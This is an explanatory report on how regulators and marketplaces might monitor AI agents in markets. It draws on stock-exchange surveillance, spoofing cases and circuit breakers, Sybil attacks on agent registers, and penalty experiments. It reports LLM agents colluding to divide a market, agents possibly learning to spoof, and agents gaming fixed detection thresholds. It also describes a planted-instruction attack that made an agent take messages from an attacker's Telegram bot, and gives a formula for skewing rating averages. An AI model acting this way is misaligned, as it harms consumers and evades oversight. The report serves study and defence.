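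Grouping builders by their bids is also error-prone. With the alarm set at a correlation of +0.80, the test identified 96% of the 24 pairs known to share an operator and wrongly matched about 5% of the others. Across all 1,128 possible pairs, that would mean 23 correct matches and about 60 false ones, though some of those 60 pairs may share an operator that nobody has recorded. With a stricter setting, the grouping split one operator's five names and merged two separate operators. Grouping by bidding patterns alone raised the index by 42% to 189%, depending on technical choices. Xu and colleagues accept that the method only makes sense alongside ownership records. But an operator that deliberately hides behind many names, known as a Sybil attack, would try to keep out of those records.

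The proposal's most serious gap is that, as tested, it doesn't address shared models. It finds companies that bid under several names. Two firms whose agents have a correlation of +0.053 would still count as two, because the grouping starts at about +0.80. Detecting shared models would require knowing which model each bidder uses. A marketplace operator normally doesn't know this, and an agent provider knows it only for its own customers, so the operator would have to ask bidders to declare it.

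Even with declarations, counting models would give the wrong number of independent bidders. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a standard formula in which *N* agents with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Ten forecasting agents on one model had error correlations of about 0.68, making them equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Ten agents on different models were equivalent to 2.2. For ten bidding agents with a correlation of 0.053, the same formula gives 6.8. The formula was designed for forecasts and is only a rough guide to bids, but the result suggests that treating ten firms on one model as a single bidder would be far too harsh, at least for the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

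Counting model developers, by contrast, may overstate how independent the models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It recommends measuring how models behave together on the task in question. An auction operator could run the declared models on the same test orders and measure how closely their bids agree. Because wording changed the results so much in Sheng and Guo's experiment, the operator would have to use the firms' real instructions, which the firms may not want to hand over.

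A seller may be able to protect itself without any of this by changing how it sets prices. Sheng and Guo designed an auction that uses each advertiser's bid to judge what the others can afford, and sets the winner's price accordingly. It earned 6.2% more than an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or a well-chosen minimum, whichever is higher. In their experiment, bids moved together because the ad slots were worth more to everyone at certain times. Nobody has tested whether the design also works when bids move together only because the bidders share a model.

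## Surveillance of automated trading on stock exchanges

Intermediaries on Ethereum publish the builders' bids, so anyone can compare them. Stock exchanges don't publish who placed each order, but brokers and exchanges have to record it, and regulators can search the records. Programs have placed most orders on large exchanges for well over a decade, so finance has the longest experience of watching automated traders. Most of these programs are not AI agents. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research.

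### What brokers and exchanges record

An order to buy 500 shares may pass through two brokers, split between two exchanges, change price, and end partly in a trade and partly in a cancellation. In the United States, the brokers and exchanges must report each of these steps, with the time, to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes how the database works. Each firm gives the order its own number. When one firm passes the order to another, the database links the two numbers to build the order's whole history. Each customer also has a code, so an investigator can follow one customer's orders across several brokers.

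The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 included an estimate of 58 billion a day. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, nearly three times the original estimate. Cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, according to the SEC, but that is less than a dollar per million events.

Since January 2026, the SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail has not had to hold customers' names or other account details, so an investigator who finds a suspicious pattern must ask the broker whose code it is. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, also plans to restructure the system and rescind the 2012 rule that created it, as Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*. The SEC may fund and run the database itself, though probably not before late 2027, according to Accounting Today. A critic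 quoted by FTF News expects the cost cuts to weaken the database piece by piece.

In Europe, firms report their completed trades to a national regulator, and since 2018 these reports have identified the person or algorithm within the firm that made the decision. Brokers and exchanges must also watch for market abuse. If they reasonably suspect it, they must promptly send the regulator a "suspicious transaction and order report". The duty covers changed or cancelled orders as well as completed trades, and the firm must not warn the customer. Britain kept these rules when it left the European Union. In *Composing the future*, Holland (2025), the director of market oversight at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said the regulator receives more than 8 billion transaction reports a year and 400 million order-book messages a day.

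The raw data let a regulator find patterns that no single firm could see, while a suspicious-order report comes from someone who knows the customer and can explain why an order looks odd. The FCA calls firms the first line of defence against market abuse. The weakness of relying on firms is that they may have to report a profitable customer or their own traders.

### Spoofing

A spoofer places orders to mislead other traders and cancels them before anyone can accept them. Suppose buyers of gold futures are offering $1,900.00 an ounce and sellers are asking $1,900.20. A trader who wants ten contracts of 100 ounces each places a genuine order to buy them at $1,900.00, then adds orders to sell 300 contracts at $1,900.40 and above. Other traders see the large sell orders and expect the price to fall, so one of them sells the trader ten contracts at $1,900.00. The trader then cancels the sell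 orders, having saved 20 cents an ounce, or $200 in total.

Surveillance software can look for this in the order records. One measure is order imbalance, the number of contracts that traders have offered to buy minus the number they have offered to sell, divided by the total. If there were 100 on each side at the start, the imbalance was 0. The trader's orders bring the totals to 110 to buy and 400 to sell, so the imbalance falls to −0.57. It returns to 0 once the trader has bought the ten contracts and cancelled the rest.

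A high cancellation rate is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because an honest market maker can have one too. A market maker offers to buy and sell all day and earns the small gap between the two prices. Whenever the market moves, it has to cancel its quotes and post new ones. If it posts 1,000 quotes and trades on 30 of them, it cancels 97%.

| Signal | Spoofer in the example | Typical market maker |
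|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rate | cancels the large orders but leaves the small one | cancels most orders, on both sides |
| Order imbalance | adds large orders on one side only | usually offers similar amounts on both sides |
| Timing | cancels its sell orders just after it buys | keeps selling after it buys, to get rid of what it bought |

Timing is probably the most useful of these signals, because it connects the cancelled orders to a trade that benefited from them. Without such a trade, even extreme behaviour is hard to interpret. Crossing Wall Street's *4% of Trading Activity Last Week Was Due to a Mysterious Algorithm* describes a program that placed orders in about 500 stocks in bursts of 25 milliseconds and never made a trade. The reason for the orders was unclear, and they could have been an attempt to slow down competitors, a test or a fault.

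American law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. Spoofers enter orders "with the intent to cancel them before execution", in the words of Berkovitz (2020), then a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. All traders are willing to cancel an order if the market changes, but it is an offence to plan the cancellation from the start.

Investigators rely largely on repetition to show intent. Suppose a trader had large sell orders open during 100 separate purchases, and cancelled them within a second of buying in 90 cases. If honest traders do this in only 10 cases out of 100, the trader would need to explain the difference. Messages between traders and the design of a trading program can also help show intent. In the first American criminal trial for spoofing, in 2015, the programmer who had built Michael Coscia's trading software testified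 that Coscia wanted it to act like a decoy.

An agent that learns to spoof by itself may leave no evidence of this kind. If it is trained only to make money, it might discover that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, even if nobody asked for a decoy. In a report summarised by Mondaq, the FCA warns that groups of agents might spoof or collude without human involvement, and that current surveillance systems may not recognise it. The pattern would still be in the order data, but an investigator would need the agent's training records and instructions to establish what its owner knew.

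### JPMorgan, 2008 to 2020

Traders at JPMorgan's offices in New York, London and Singapore spoofed the markets for precious metals and US Treasury futures from at least 2008 to 2016, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). They placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders, and the heads of both trading desks took part. Schoenberg and Robinson (2020) reported in *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve 'spoofing' case* that fifteen traders cost others in these markets more than $300 million.

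A hedge fund operator and two metals traders sued JPMorgan over spoofing in 2015 (Abdel-Qader, 2020, *JPMorgan Pays $920 Million to Settle Long-Running Spoofing Probes*). The CFTC (2020) announced a $920 million settlement on 29 September 2020, and the bank admitted wrongdoing. The lawsuit came about seven years after the spoofing began, and the penalty about twelve years after. Detection took less time than the penalty, since investigators also had to prove the case.

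JPMorgan was a licensed firm with known traders and a duty to supervise them. The CFTC alleged that one of JPMorgan's subsidiaries, a registered broker, had failed to identify, investigate and stop the misconduct, according to Orrick's *Bank settles spoofing charges with CFTC, SEC, and DOJ* (2020). Better records alone would not have solved this. The Consolidated Audit Trail would have missed these orders because it covers stocks and options but not futures.

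### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell by 5% to 15% before recovering, according to the official report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those moments earlier, some at a penny or less per share and others at as much as $100,000.

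The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous. A large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, then used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth more than $4 billion. The investor set the program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

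During the flash crash, trading volume was a poor measure of demand. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

This was dangerous because the program tried to sell more whenever trading volume rose, even if no new buyers had arrived. In a hypothetical case, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by trading with each other, it would try to sell 3,600. As futures prices fell, other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

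CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, defended the seller in a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), calling the sale a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly rejected a systemic cause and blamed one badly timed order, placed with a program that ignored price. The order mattered, but if a lawful order of that size can throw a market into chaos, the market has a weakness that checks on individual traders won't find.

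In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in London, with spoofing the E-Mini, including on the day of the crash. The official report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists have disputed how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Regulators took almost five months to publish that report, partly because they had to piece together records from many markets. The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail 20 days after the crash. The trail would now make the share trades much easier to reconstruct, but not the futures trades that came first.

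### What circuit breakers can and cannot do

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows trading when prices or orders pass a set limit. During the Flash Crash, a circuit breaker stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, probably because the pause interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return.

American exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have limits too. For most large companies, the price can't move more than 5% from its recent average. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

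A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing who is at fault, which is its main strength in a case like the Flash Crash. It therefore halts trading whether a faulty program or a real disaster caused the price to fall. If a company's factory has burned down, its share price should fall, and the pause only delays this. A halt can also prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so, and some may rush to sell before it begins.

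A breaker also stops only the market it controls. The five-second pause in the E-Mini did not prevent the absurd prices for individual shares, which continued until about 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled the worst trades. Nor does a breaker prevent small harms. The spoofer in the gold example gains $200 from a price difference of about 0.01%, which is far too small to trigger a breaker with any sensible limit.

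### A projection: buying agents that all switch supplier

Agents that buy goods could cause a similar chain of reactions. This is a projection, since nobody appears to have reported such a case.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, supply paper cups to 3,000 cafés. Each company serves 1,000 cafés a day and could serve 1,200. Every café uses an agent to place its orders. On Monday, A announces a one-day delay, and all its customers' agents switch to B, which has the next best rating. B receives 2,000 orders but can fill only 1,200, so 800 cafés get no cups.

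B's rating drops, and on Tuesday all 2,000 agents switch to C, which now has 3,000 orders and can fill 1,200. The other 1,800 cafés get no cups, although A and B have no orders and could have supplied 2,400 cafés between them that day, enough for all of them.

Each agent did what its café would have wanted, so a monitor that read any one agent's log would find nothing wrong. The same thing could happen with agents running on different models, as long as they saw the same ratings and reacted in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, sharing a model made bids only slightly more alike.

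A marketplace operator could notice that A had lost all its customers in one morning, when it normally loses perhaps ten a day. The operator could then apply a circuit breaker that limits each supplier's growth to 20% a day. On Monday, B and C would each take 200 of A's customers, and the other 600 would wait a day for their cups. On Tuesday, all three suppliers could meet demand.

This breaker would have the same weaknesses as those on exchanges. If A had gone bankrupt, the breaker would leave 600 cafés waiting for cups that would never arrive. It also couldn't stop agents from ordering through another marketplace or by email. A café couldn't recover a day's lost sales, whereas an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price.

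Markets for goods have some protection that stock markets lack. Many businesses have supply contracts, deliveries take time, and a supplier can stop accepting orders when it runs out. These frictions would slow the chain of reactions, though agents that can find and order from a new supplier in seconds would remove some of them.

### What supervisors are doing in 2026

The Bank of England is studying how AI agents might react to one another in financial markets. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden said in June that the Bank was running experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They are building simulations to find which features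 of an agent's design could lead to herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once. The work may also explore whether markets need a circuit breaker or "kill switch" for faulty AI models.

There is little autonomous trading to observe so far. The Bank and the FCA surveyed financial firms in 2026, and 80% of the 105 that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Firms more often had controls on data risks before deployment than continuing checks afterwards. This approach would suit trading agents poorly, because their behaviour depends on what other traders do.

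Supervisors should interpret unusual trading by learning algorithms carefully. A supervisor who saw only the orders of the Q-learners in Tran and Yu's financial market might have suspected a cartel, when the cause was a flaw in how the algorithms learned.

The FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the regulator was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its own monitoring of wholesale markets, where financial firms trade with one another. He said its data sets amounted to a billion rows a day. In October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave more detail in the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The agent will supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale transactions, and was still in development, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good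 and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

National Law Review (2026) explains that the aim is to free human supervisors for more complex work. Whether that happens will depend on the agent's error rate, which the FCA does not appear to have published. If the agent checked a billion rows a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce 1,000 false alerts daily. Supervisors would spend their time on those unless the agent could also investigate and dismiss most of them. Holland has argued that markets still need analysts who understand context and intent. Spoofing is a good example, because the same cancellation can be honest or criminal depending on the trader's intent.

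The CMA is developing agents for the consumer markets where shopping agents operate. According to National Law Review, the CMA plans customised agentic AI to detect harm to consumers at scale, and an "Internet Lab" that simulates customers' journeys through websites and saves the evidence. It already has a tool that scans public tenders for signs of bid-rigging. These projects could help monitor open agent markets, but the CMA would have to gather much of the data itself because shops don't send it a record of every order.

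### What open agent markets lack

| | Stock exchanges | Open markets with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | investors trade through licensed brokers | strangers can bring any agent |
| Identity | the broker knows the customer | most agents don't identify themselves to shops |
| Records | brokers and exchanges report in a common format | each provider and marketplace keeps its own logs |
| Duty to report | firms must report trades and, in Europe, suspicious orders | usually no general duty to report an agent's suspicious behaviour |

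A regulator can exclude a broker by revoking its licence, and the broker can't easily return under another name. A banned AI agent is harder to keep out. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that a developer could replace a banned model with a copy that differs by 1% and start again with a clean reputation. A ban would work better if it applied to the person or firm behind the agent, which requires knowing who that is.

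*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), an article on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests starting with payments. Regulators could make people register any digital wallet that an agent controls, limit how much it can spend, and require payment firms to flag unusual activity. They could also prepare powers to cut agents off in an emergency, and relax the rules if the fears proved exaggerated. This would be much cheaper than recording every offer and message, but it would miss anything that doesn't involve a payment, such as a spoofed order or an offer that an agent never read.

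A limited duty to report is also emerging in Britain. The FCA says that firms' incident reports must cover significant AI failures and near-misses, and it plans a framework covering the identity and authority of agents in finance. These duties apply only to firms the FCA regulates, so a bank might have to report that its agent nearly sent a customer's savings to a fraudster, but a shop whose agent nearly sent a refund to one would usually have nobody to report it to.

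## Networks of agents that no single operator controls

When agents from different companies deal with one another over the open internet, there may be no exchange, no broker and no duty to keep records. In their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of common governance.

### What a monitor can do at each tier

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer's agents read, check and pay claims. Under federated governance, several organisations send agents into a shared environment and accept its rules. The participants may write those rules together, or a marketplace operator may set them. In an open environment, nobody sets rules for everyone.

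| Tier | Why one agent can trust another | What monitoring is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | its own organisation deployed both | one organisation can log everything and stop any agent |
| Federated | the shared rules and their operator vouch for it | each firm logs its own agents, and sees other records only if the rules require sharing |
| Open | it can verify particular claims, or it has no reason to | each firm watches its own agents; the rest depends on public records and voluntary standards |

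Even a single organisation with a complete log can fail to find the cause of a problem. Investigators may be unable to tell which step was decisive, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions combined to do the harm. The projected shortage of paper cups is an example.

A firm can also change tier without noticing. A help desk built for human customers becomes part of a shared system as soon as a customer sends an agent to it. Reid and colleagues also describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent open a Telegram channel and take messages from an attacker's bot. A monitor that watched only the agent's official channels would have missed that conversation.

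### Where the evidence breaks

In one example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days in an online marketplace. Partway through, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it could still agree to pay, say, $16,000.

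The buyer's log contains the new limit and shows that the agent never checked the limit again. The supplier's log records only that an agent with apparent authority accepted an offer. The marketplace has the messages sent through its site. To reconstruct the event, someone has to match the names that each company uses for the same agent, reconcile their clocks and find out whether both meant the same thing by "authorised". The supplier may already have shipped the servers by the time this is done. Each company could also edit its log before handing it over, and a $16,000 dispute gives both a reason to do so.

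### Joining the logs

Reid and colleagues' remedy has four parts.

1. **Identity.** Every agent has an identifier tied to a verified principal, which any counterparty can check. The supplier can then confirm whose agent it is dealing with, and an investigator can find the same agent in both logs.
2. **Signed records.** Each company signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, but the company can't later deny having made it.
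3. **A shared log that shows tampering.** One common method is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If the buyer later changed Tuesday's limit, Tuesday's fingerprint would no longer match the copy in Wednesday's entry.
4. **Alerts across agents.** Software compares the companies' records and looks for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another, or supposedly independent agents that change their supply at the same moment. An alert can trigger a circuit breaker.

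In the server dispute, the first three parts would show that the buyer lowered the limit before the deal and that its agent didn't check. A signed mandate would help only if the agent had to present a current one. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents confirm the terms before committing and that a cooling-off period follow.

The joined log can't show an action that nobody recorded, and if two companies sign the same false account, the log will preserve it. The alerts would also include the same kinds of false alarm that price screens produce.

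### Who pays, who reads and who stays away

A marketplace operator could pay for a joined log out of its fees, but nobody has taken on that cost in an open environment. Technical standards for identity exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation to issue the credentials and no funding model for one. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. They think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to do the same for agents, but none had taken up the task by August 2026.

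Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it, there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly, but this works poorly for agents that run for months.

Reid and colleagues don't specify who may read the shared log. Competitors probably shouldn't, because a record of every rival's prices and rejected offers would make tacit collusion easier. The companies could instead keep the contents themselves and put only fingerprints of the contents in the shared log. In a dispute they would hand over the contents, and the fingerprints would show whether anyone had changed them. This wouldn't work for alerts, because software can't compare prices from fingerprints. The operator, an auditor or a regulator would have to read the actual figures.

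Most faults harm the agent's own principal, so firms have a reason to look for them. Collusion is different because the firms profit and their customers pay more. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require firms to monitor for collusion and hand over the results. A marketplace operator can impose such a rule, though an operator that earns a commission may also benefit from high prices. If the sellers write the rules themselves, the requirement will probably have to come from the law. In an open environment, firms whose agents collude can decline to join.

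### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Tying agents to verified principals also makes it harder for one party to pose as many (a Sybil attack). The best-known example comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026. Its agents post, comment, vote and earn reputation points called karma.

On 31 January, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to anyone on the internet. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz pointed out that Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI.

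The ratio shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of support. If a Moltbook-style market let one owner's 88 agents each recommend a seller, a buyer's agent would see 88 recommendations that all came from one person. The ratio is an average, and the 17,000 are accounts, so there could be fewer owners. It doesn't prove that anyone attacked Moltbook, since a person may run many agents for honest reasons.

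Moltbook's operator could have limited registrations and already held the list of owners. Outsiders learned the ratio only because of a security fault. A network without an operator may have no such list.

Even a reliable list of owners would not stop every attack of this kind. Reid and colleagues cite research by Cui and Du in which an attacker took control of a minority of the agents in a debate and used them to lead the rest to a false consensus. The hijacked agents would still have genuine, separate owners.

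### Ratings and payments on public blockchains

Some agents already trade on networks without an operator. ERC-8004, a standard for public registers of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, went live on 29 January 2026. One register lists agents and another holds ratings of them. The agents can pay one another through x402, a system that attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. Anyone can follow every transfer between wallets on a public blockchain, whereas a bank can't see most accounts at other banks. But wallet owners don't have to identify themselves, as bank customers do.

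Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registers on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
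| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical fee to post a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and most reviewers appeared to be coordinating. The Sybil figures are inferred from behaviour, so some flagged reviewers may be innocent, such as a company that tests agents automatically from several wallets. The figures also cover new registers in their first few months, and don't measure fraud in the underlying trade.

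Posting 1,000 fake ratings on Base would cost about $2.70, but an attacker may need only one. The register accepts almost any number as a rating, and a simple average gives an extreme number enormous weight. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker posts a rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

A single rating of 410 raises the average of an agent with nine ratings from 60 to 95. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop such extreme cases, but most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score would still make a large difference.

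The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a second wallet. Its designers warned about Sybils (multiple identities controlled by one party) and expected users to choose which reviewers to count. They did not intend the plain average of all ratings to measure trust. Xiong and colleagues point out that the services that would judge the reviewers did not yet exist.

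Ratings would be more credible if they came with proof of purchase. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, reports that over 98% of ratings include neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. Requiring proof would make fake ratings more expensive, but perhaps not by much, because an owner can pay their own agent from another wallet and lose only the transaction fee.

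### Finding fakes by behaviour and by connections

A monitor can look for identities that behave alike. Accounts may be fakes if they registered in the same minute, received their first money from the same wallet or use the same wording. All these clues can also have innocent causes. Of the 98,702 agents with usable descriptions in Xiong and colleagues' data, 77% shared just 50 texts. A test for copied text would flag most of these agents, though many owners may only have kept a platform's standard wording.

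Ownership records can make control look more or less concentrated than it is. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the agents, but some large holders register agents for other people. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Those addresses may belong to thousands of customers, or one customer may control many of them. The same problem arose in counting the independent builders on Ethereum from their bids.

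Another method maps who deals with whom as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each relationship is a line. An attacker can draw any number of lines between its own fake identities, but it needs other people's cooperation to connect them to honest agents. *AgentValve* relies on this to limit the damage an attacker can do. Suppose three honest agents are each willing to risk $50 on one of the attacker's identities. The attacker can take at most $150 from them, whether it has one identity or 10,000.

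This limit doesn't require anyone to decide which agents are fake, so it avoids false accusations. But honest newcomers get little or no credit because they have no connections, and an attacker can earn some by making a few genuine sales. Careless honest agents also raise the limit for everyone they trust.

Graphs could also reveal dangerous groups of agents. Reid and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to map which agents influence which, then look for capabilities that a group has but no single member does. One agent might collect card numbers, another open shop accounts and a third resell goods. A legitimate retailer's ordering, payment and delivery agents could form a similar pattern, so an investigator would still have to find out what the group was doing.

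A marketplace operator could draw such a graph for its own site. In an open environment nobody can see all the interactions, and Reid and colleagues say that methods for combining partial views from volunteers are at an early stage. Blockchain payments reveal some of these interactions, but not the messages or instructions behind them.

### The privacy objection to proof of personhood

A more direct defence is proof of personhood, which allows each human at most one root credential. A person could still run 88 agents, but all 88 would trace back to the same credential, so a rating system could count them as one. Reid and colleagues note that existing personhood checks often rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and are hard to scale. People could also sell or rent out their credentials, as some already write fake reviews for money. Companies would need a separate rule, because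 one owner can set up several.

The privacy objection is especially serious on a public blockchain. Anyone who connects a wallet to a name can look up every payment the wallet has made, which might include medicines, donations or a lawyer's fees. The organisation that issues the credentials would also hold a valuable list of people and their agents. A leak is a realistic worry, since Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. People without identity documents could lose access to the market.

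Reid and colleagues discuss cryptographic credentials that let an agent prove it has enough money without revealing its balance. A person might similarly prove to a marketplace that they are a verified human who hasn't registered there before, without giving a name. If they used a different pseudonym in each marketplace, nobody could easily combine records of their purchases, but a monitor also couldn't follow a fraudster from one marketplace to the next.

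### Published rules with automatic penalties

Identities and logs only help find misconduct, so a market also needs a way to discourage it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested automatic penalties in a game with two firms and two products. In each round, an agent at each firm decides how much of each product to make.

The game comes from earlier research by Lin and colleagues, in which a product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it on sale. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. If the firms competed, each would make about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both products would sell for about $63, and each firm would earn $1,444 a round. If each firm made only its cheaper product, it would sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. Lin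 and colleagues' agents often divided the market this way without exchanging any messages.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In one, the agents had no rules against collusion. In another, their instructions forbade collusion and dividing the market, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program with fixed thresholds watched the firms' output for signs of collusion, such as each firm specialising in one product. It used no language model. When it found enough evidence, a second program applied penalties from a published list:

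- a warning, which cost nothing;
- fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200;
- suspension from the market for a fixed number of rounds, for example five.

Firms that returned to competitive behaviour could earn credits that reduced their fines. Every round, the agents received a notice stating their current status and how to improve it. The programs recorded each penalty in a permanent log and never altered the agents' proposals. The researchers call the published rules a governance graph because they map every status a firm can have and the permitted moves between statuses.

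Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market beyond what competition would produce.

| | No rules | Instruction only | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

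Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. The instruction lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Stronger models may obey a simple ban more reliably, as GPT-5.4 did in Riemer and colleagues' pricing game.

In theory, a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin and colleagues' version of the game, dividing the market gains each firm $356 a round, so if the chance of a fine is 50%, the fine must be at least $711. On a profit of $1,800, a 35% fine is only $630, which is too small, but a 75% fine would be large enough.

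The main weakness of the experiment is that the collusion score uses the same kind of evidence as the penalties, so agents could learn to avoid the pattern without lowering their prices. Suppose each firm made 40 units of its cheap product and 20 of the other. The price would still be $70 and each firm would earn $1,600, well above the competitive profit, yet the collusion score would be only 1. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Average profits in their runs fell by only about 16% under enforcement, and part of that fall came from the fines.

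### Whether false alarms would drive out honest traders

The researchers chose thresholds to keep false alarms rare, but the experiment had no group of firms known to be honest, so its false-positive rate can't be calculated. Of the 90 runs with enforced rules, 81 had at least one penalty or other enforcement action, and 43 ended with a score of 1, the lowest that occurred. At least 34 runs therefore had both an enforcement action and a final score of 1. Enforcement may have stopped collusion early in those runs, or the program may have penalised firms that were competing all along.

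Honest firms can easily produce the suspicious pattern. If the second product cost a firm $80 to make and sold for $70, the firm would leave it to its competitor. The two firms would then specialise completely without colluding, and a marketplace operator that didn't know their costs couldn't distinguish this from collusion.

Starting with a warning protects firms from random errors. If an honest firm has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round and a fine requires two alarms in a row, the chance of a fine in any two consecutive rounds is 1 in 10,000. In the experiment, the program also blocked 244 suspensions because the evidence had not persisted long enough. But these safeguards don't help the firm with the $80 product, because the program would misread its costs in every round.

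The $200 minimum fine would be hardest on small traders. If a marketplace copied it and wrongly fined 5% of honest sellers each week, a seller with a weekly profit of $100 would lose an average of $10 a week, a tenth of its profit. A seller with a weekly profit of $5,000 would pay 35% of it when fined, for an average loss of $87.50 a week, less than 2% of its profit. Colluding sellers could pay their fines from the extra money they make by colluding, so honest small sellers might well be the first to leave. An operator could reduce this risk by dropping the minimum and letting sellers appeal with evidence of their costs.

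Penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that agents might avoid legitimate cooperation for fear of punishment. It describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which collusion between simple learning algorithms fell almost to zero as penalties rose. The penalty applied whenever a price was above the market average, so in a real market it would also punish an honest seller who charged more for a better product.

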